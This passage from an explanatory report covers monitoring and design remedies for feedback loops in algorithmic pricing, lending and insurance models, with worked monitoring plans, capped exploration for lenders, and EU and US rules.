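*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* divides monitoring into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. When there is feedback, the respond stage needs the most care, because automatic retraining can move a system towards a distorted stable point. For example, a shop that reprices 1,000 products every day and adds a small random change to each price could use the following plan.

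| Measure | Frequency | Alarm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running sum of errors in predicted sales | Daily | The sum passes 4 standard deviations | Look for the cause before retraining |
| Price sensitivity estimated from the random changes alone, compared with the estimate the software uses | Monthly, on the last 150 days | They differ by more than two standard errors | Set prices with the estimate from the random changes |
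| Correlation of the random changes with rivals' prices on the same day | Monthly, on the last 90 days | Above 0.21 or below −0.21 | Change the timing of the experiments and ask the software supplier how it schedules them |
| Correlation of each week's average price deviation with the next week's | Quarterly, on the last 100 weeks | Above 0.8, or a clear rise | Run a planned change to measure the gain |

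Comparing price sensitivities matters most here because it can reveal a loop that has already settled. In the earlier example, sellers at the joint-monopoly price estimated a slope of −0.6 when the true slope was −1. If a seller randomly changes its price by up to 0.10 in either direction, and its daily sales typically vary by 0.1 for other reasons, it needs about 150 days to detect the difference. If sales vary by 0.2, it needs nearly 600 days, though it can save time by pooling data from similar products.

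A shop with 1,000 products will also get about 50 false alarms a month if it tests each product at the 5 percent level. It should therefore test whole categories, or set a stricter limit for single products.

### A monitoring plan for a lender

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a month, refuses half of them, and then approves 2 percent of the refused applicants at random. That gives it 100 randomly approved loans a month.

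| Measure | Frequency | Alarm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI of applicants' scores and records against a fixed starting date | Monthly | Above 0.1 for a first look, above 0.25 for a full investigation | Find the source, such as enquiries by other lenders |
| Payments missed in the first three months, compared with the number expected | Monthly | The running sum passes 4 standard deviations | Check for changes in terms or in the economy, and delay retraining until the cause is known |
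| Predicted and actual defaults after 12 months, with random approvals kept separate | Quarterly | They differ by more than two standard errors | Refit the model, giving the random loans enough weight to represent all refused applicants |
| Defaults among borrowers who got slightly different interest rates at random | Yearly | The groups differ by more than two standard errors | Include the effect of the rate in the model |
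| Later repayments to other lenders by people the lender refused | Yearly | They repay more often than predicted | Make more random loans to similar applicants |

The lender's most informative measure is also its slowest. After the first year, only the first month's random loans have reached 12 months. The lender has 1,850 complete outcomes after about two and a half years, and even these may be too few for any one small group. Checking the results every quarter also raises the chance of a false alarm, to as much as 19 percent a year if each test has a 5 percent chance. A stricter limit solves this but delays detection further.

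An insurer could follow much the same plan, using the number of claims reported in the first months instead of missed payments. It can't use random approvals to find out how expensive slow injury claims will become, so it should compare policies of the same age and record the price it charged for each one. Otherwise it may correct the same shortfall twice, as in the underwriting cycle described earlier. Another problem arises if the insurer sends high-risk claimants to better treatment, because they will later look less risky. The Actuaries Institute recommends measuring that effect with a control group, ideally a random one.

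### What one firm cannot see

Even with these measures, a firm doesn't know which models its rivals use, whom they refuse, or whether they buy from the same supplier. It may find that its decisions affect its data without learning which other firms are involved. Feng and colleagues list interactions among several algorithms as an open research problem, and most of the tests described here come from work on a single model.

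Platforms are best placed to detect loops in pricing. A marketplace such as Amazon stores every seller's prices and the time of each change. For each pair of sellers, it could estimate how strongly each one's price follows the other's, multiply the two figures, and flag the pair if the product exceeds 1. A few days of prices would have been enough to detect the loop between the two booksellers. A platform also knows how much each seller sold, so it could compare how sensitive buyers actually are to price with the prices that sellers settle on. But it may earn a commission on each sale, which would give it little reason to act against high prices.

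Credit bureaus could do something similar for loans. Their files show how other lenders respond after one lender cuts a borrower's limit. A bureau that also received records of refusals, as Italy's credit register does, could count the people whom every lender refuses and compare that number with the number expected if lenders decided independently. To learn whether those people would have repaid, the bureau would need at least one lender to lend to some of them at random and report the results.

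A financial supervisor may be able to obtain data from several firms at once, so it could combine their evidence. Suppose five lenders each make small random changes to their decisions and log them. By comparing each log with every lender's later data, the supervisor could estimate all 25 influences, including each lender's influence on itself, and compute the gain of the whole network. The supervisor would have to keep the logs confidential, since firms that could see each other's planned price changes would find it easier to keep prices high.

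## Design choices and legal duties that keep errors correctable

A firm can't observe all of a feedback loop that runs through its rivals, but it decides how its own system learns. The right remedy depends on why the error persists. For example, smaller retraining steps can stabilize a loop that overshoots, but they give a lender no information about the applicants it refuses.

| Failure | Remedy | Main cost | What remains uncorrected |
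|---|---|---|---|
| Each retraining overshoots | Smaller steps, or averaging over past data | Slower response to real changes | Distortion at the stable point |
| Prices or estimates run away | Limits on changes, automatic halts | Justified changes stop too | Distorted values within the limits |
| No outcomes for refused applicants | Approving some of them | Defaults, and harm to borrowers | Defaults caused by the lender's own terms |
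| Data over-represent some cases | Reweighting | Noisier estimates | Groups with no data at all |
| Demand estimates omit rivals' prices | Including those prices | Data collection, sometimes lower revenue | Software that learns to match rivals' moves |
| Models learn from models' output | Keeping original data, adding real data, outside checks | New data and checking | Errors in the original data or the checker |

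### When slower updates help

Smaller steps help when outcomes move against predictions, as when a traffic forecast sends drivers to another road. In the earlier example, half-steps changed the gain from −1.2 to −0.1. But when outcomes follow predictions, smaller steps slow the recovery from errors. The home-price loop has a gain of perhaps 0.8, so an error shared by all homes falls to a tenth of its size in about ten rounds. If Zillow moved its estimates only a quarter of the way towards each new fit, the gain would be 0.95 and the same recovery would take 45 rounds. A firm should find out whether its gain is positive or negative, for instance by making a planned change, before it reduces its step size.

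Smaller steps also delay the response to events outside the loop. Suppose the average repair bill rises by $400 and an insurer closes half the remaining gap in its estimate at each quarterly retraining. After three retrainings, the estimate is still $50 too low.

Averaging over all past data causes a similar delay, and in pricing it can preserve the error itself. If a shop's prices once rose together with a rival's, it may need thousands of periods of small experiments to outweigh the records of that rise, so it may do best to discard them. An insurer that trains models on artificial claims should instead keep its original real claims. It also needs new real claims, since those from ten years ago reflect what repairs cost then.

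### Limits and halts

A limit on daily price changes would have given the two Amazon booksellers more time to notice their loop. With a limit of 5 percent a day, their prices would have taken two weeks to double instead of three days.

Halting the repricing would have worked better. If one bookseller's software had frozen its price, the other's would have repriced once more and then stopped. Either seller could therefore have stopped the loop without knowing the other's rule, but would have had to change its own multiplier before restarting.

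The limits must leave room for real changes in cost, so they miss smaller errors. In the two-seller market used earlier, the joint-monopoly price is only a third higher than the competitive price, and few shops would set limits tight enough to catch that difference.

Halts can also conflict with exploration. If a lender stops all approvals because missed payments have risen, it stops collecting the repayments that would show when the trouble has passed. It would do better to keep making a few loans.

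### Exploration with a cap on bad loans

A lender that randomly approves some applicants it would otherwise refuse doesn't know how many will default. *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis, 2024) presents a method that limits the lender's losses even if all of these applicants default.

The lender first chooses α, the largest acceptable share of bad loans. It then separates the types of applicant whose outcomes it has seen often enough from those it hasn't. For the familiar types, it trains a model to meet a stricter limit, α_f. The gap between the two limits pays for exploration:

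exploratory loans = ordinary loans × (α − α_f) / (1 − α).

With α at 15 percent and α_f at 10 percent, 1,700 ordinary loans allow 100 exploratory ones. If 170 of the ordinary loans and all 100 exploratory ones go bad, 270 of the 1,800 loans are bad, or exactly 15 percent.

The lender picks the exploratory borrowers by lottery. It can give better odds to applicants its model rates highly, or to groups it has seldom accepted, as long as nobody's chance is zero. Once it has explored a type of applicant enough, it treats that type as familiar. Keswani and colleagues proved that, with enough applicants in each round, the method very probably stays within the limit and eventually does about as well as the best model that meets it.

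The main test used census data on about 251,000 Californians and treated an income above $50,000 as a stand-in for repayment. The simulated lender earned $200 for approving someone who would repay and lost $500 for approving someone who wouldn't. It started with a skewed sample and then received 40 batches of applicants. The last column of the table shows the gap in approval rates between creditworthy Black and white applicants.

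| Method | Average revenue per batch | Bad approvals | Racial gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal model, trained with all outcomes known | $75,700 | 14% | 12 |
| Retraining without deliberate exploration | $71,100 | 14% | 11 |
| Capped exploration, four versions | $71,500 to $74,700 | 15% | 6 to 8 |
| Three earlier exploration methods without a cap | −$17,200 to $44,900 | 12% to 35% | 2 to 12 |

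Capped exploration earned at most 5 percent more than retraining without it, a difference well within the standard errors. On a German data set of only 1,000 borrowers, two of the four versions earned more than plain retraining and two earned less or about the same. These results are better evidence that a lender can explore at little cost than that exploring raises profit.

The method can also entrench errors, because once a type of applicant is familiar, it stays familiar for good. If the model refuses that type, because of a run of bad luck or because its members used to be riskier, the lottery never returns to it. In the main test, the settings reduced exploration to zero by the 32nd batch. That does no harm if applicants never change, as the method assumes, but a real lender should let old evidence expire. The method also assumes that the lender learns every outcome before the next batch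 arrives, but a loan's outcome can take a year or more to become known.

Exploratory loans need extra weight in training because they are a small sample of the applicants a lender would otherwise refuse. The lender in the previous section approved 5,000 of its 10,000 monthly applicants, plus 100 of the other 5,000 at random. Each of those 100 stands for 50 applicants, so it needs a weight of 50. Such large weights reduce precision, and the 5,100 outcomes estimate the average default rate of all applicants only about as well as 392 outcomes from a purely random sample would. Reweighting can't replace exploration, because it requires at least some outcomes from each group.

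### Watching rivals without following them

A shop can correct its demand estimate by including rivals' prices, but the same data let its software match every price cut, which discourages rivals from cutting.

As a compromise, the shop could use the full price history to estimate demand but respond only to rivals' average prices over the past month. A rival that cuts its price then takes sales from the shop for weeks. Unequal response speeds can themselves raise prices, though by less than 5 percent in the earlier example. The shop could instead rely on independent price experiments, which need no data on rivals and, if they never stop, move its price back towards the competitive level.

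### Simulating a design before deployment

A firm can look for some feedback loops before anyone is exposed to them. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that simulates a system together with the people it affects. The developer lists the options, such as different approval rules, and the unknowns, such as how far a default lowers a credit score. FairSense runs each combination many times with random variation and tracks a chosen measure of unfairness. A regression then estimates how much each factor affects that measure.

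In the lending study, that measure was the difference in approval rates between Black and white applicants. Across 768 combinations, it grew by an average of 3.2 percentage points, and in about 17 percent of them it grew by 10 points or more. The choice of approval rule explained 77 percent of the variation. A rule that maximised the bank's profit widened the gap less than one meant to approve equal shares of creditworthy people in both groups. The second rule probably widened it more because it also approved more people who then defaulted, which lowered their scores.

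The measure counts only growth in the gap, so a rule that starts with a wide gap can still score well. The ranking also depends on the measure. Profit coincided with a stable gap in approvals but conflicted with keeping the groups' average credit scores from diverging.

Simulating all 768 combinations took only 2.3 hours, and simulating a selection of 33 took six minutes and ranked the factors in much the same order. The simulation's accuracy is harder to judge, because she and her colleagues didn't test the results against real lending. Their results for the two approval rules matched those of an earlier theoretical study, but that study used the same credit data. The simulation also contains only one bank, so to find loops between lenders, a developer would have to add rivals and guess how they make decisions.

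### Who bears the cost of random decisions

Random approvals may harm the people approved. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that a loan someone can't repay may damage their finances and severely lower their credit score. The borrower bears that harm, while the lender and later applicants benefit from the better data. Random approvals also mean that one of two identical applicants gets a loan and the other doesn't, but this is a weaker objection to exploration because neither would get a loan otherwise.

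The expected harm depends on whom the lender has been refusing. In the earlier example of a wrongly refused group, about 470 random loans would reveal the mistake, and about 38 of those borrowers would default while 432 would repay. But 66 percent of the loans that Monedo approved at random in Spain went bad. A rate that high makes a lottery open to everyone hard to justify, so the lender should explore mainly among applicants it came close to accepting.

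Smaller loans would limit the damage, but the lender would learn only whether people can repay small loans. The lender could also keep defaults on exploratory loans out of borrowers' credit files, though this would hide real evidence from other lenders.

Random prices do less harm to each person, but customers may resent them. In 2025 an investigation found that Instacart, a US grocery delivery service, was showing shoppers different prices for the same products at the same stores. Instacart said it had assigned shoppers to groups at random, without using personal data, and it later ended the tests (Durbin and D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools*). A shop can avoid much of this problem by drawing one random price a day for everyone, and it still learns how demand responds to price.

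### The EU's clause on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act explicitly addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that "continue to learn after being placed on the market or put into service" (European Commission, *Article 15*). Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loops.

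*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets the clause as applying to models that update continuously. It adds that a model trained only once can also change the population it serves, and that its provider may then have to act under the general duty of accuracy in Article 15(1). A lender that retrains its model every quarter falls between these cases. The accuracy duty is also poorly suited to a loop that has settled, because predictions can match outcomes perfectly and still be distorted.

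The clause covers only high-risk uses, which are listed in Annex III of the Act. These include assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance for individuals. The list does not include setting shop prices or rents, or valuing homes.

The duty does not yet apply to covered uses. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the delay first among the changes businesses should prioritise.

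Private firms' systems already on the market by the new date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. It is unclear whether retraining would count as such a change. If it doesn't, a lender could keep retraining an older model for years without having to address its feedback loops.

Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors arising from their interaction with people or "other systems", which could include another lender's model. But each provider is responsible for its own product, and nobody has to measure how much the whole loop amplifies or dampens errors. The duty is more complicated when a bank buys its model, because the supplier must design against loops that run through the bank's decisions and data.

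The amendment also lets the EU's AI Office, in cases it supervises directly, order firms to keep data and give the Office access to their systems. These powers could help trace a loop through several firms, but the Office may use what it collects only to enforce the Act.

### US rules for banks and insurers

US bank supervisors replaced their guidance on model risk on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) supersedes a 2011 letter and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC, which supervises national banks, describes the new approach as risk-based. In *OCC, Fed, and FDIC Just Replaced SR 11-7*, Leung (2026) notes that the guidance is not enforceable in itself.

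The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. Suppose a bank uses language-model agents to summarise applicants' documents and a conventional model to score the summaries. The guidance covers the scoring model but not the agents, which may misread an applicant's income and pass the error on to the scoring model. Leung reports that the agencies plan a separate request for information on AI.

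The guidance covers how each bank manages its own models. A bank can follow it carefully and still not know that its score for an applicant fell because another bank cut a credit limit.

US states do most of the country's insurance supervision. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together the state regulators, adopted a model bulletin that each state can issue. The bulletin calls for insurers to have a written programme for governing AI, which includes checking AI models for errors, unfair discrimination and drift, and overseeing outside suppliers. Each insurer may therefore examine a supplier that its competitors also use, but it isn't responsible for the combined effects of their relying on the same model.

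### State laws on pricing algorithms

Legislators in at least 30 US states considered pricing bills in 2026, Durbin and D'Innocenzio report. Maryland, New Jersey and Connecticut have restricted the use of shoppers' personal data to set prices. Maryland's and New Jersey's laws focus on groceries, while Connecticut's covers a broader range of retail purchases. The Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy warning businesses that they may break consumer-protection law if they don't disclose that they use personal data this way. These measures concern how a single seller treats its customers, so they don't address a shop that leaves rivals' prices out of its demand estimate or one that matches every rival's price.

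Laws on shared pricing software come closer to regulating loops between firms. Since January 2026, California has prohibited firms from using a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing others into adopting the algorithm's recommended prices. The law defines a common pricing algorithm as one that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data. New York's narrower law bars residential landlords from setting rents on the advice of software that pools several landlords' data, as plaintiffs accused RealPage's customers of doing.

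Both laws apply only to shared software, and California's also requires an agreement or coercion. They are therefore hard to apply to sellers whose separate programs learn to keep prices high. Neither law would have covered the two booksellers on Amazon, since each apparently used its own pricing rule and took the other's price from a public page.
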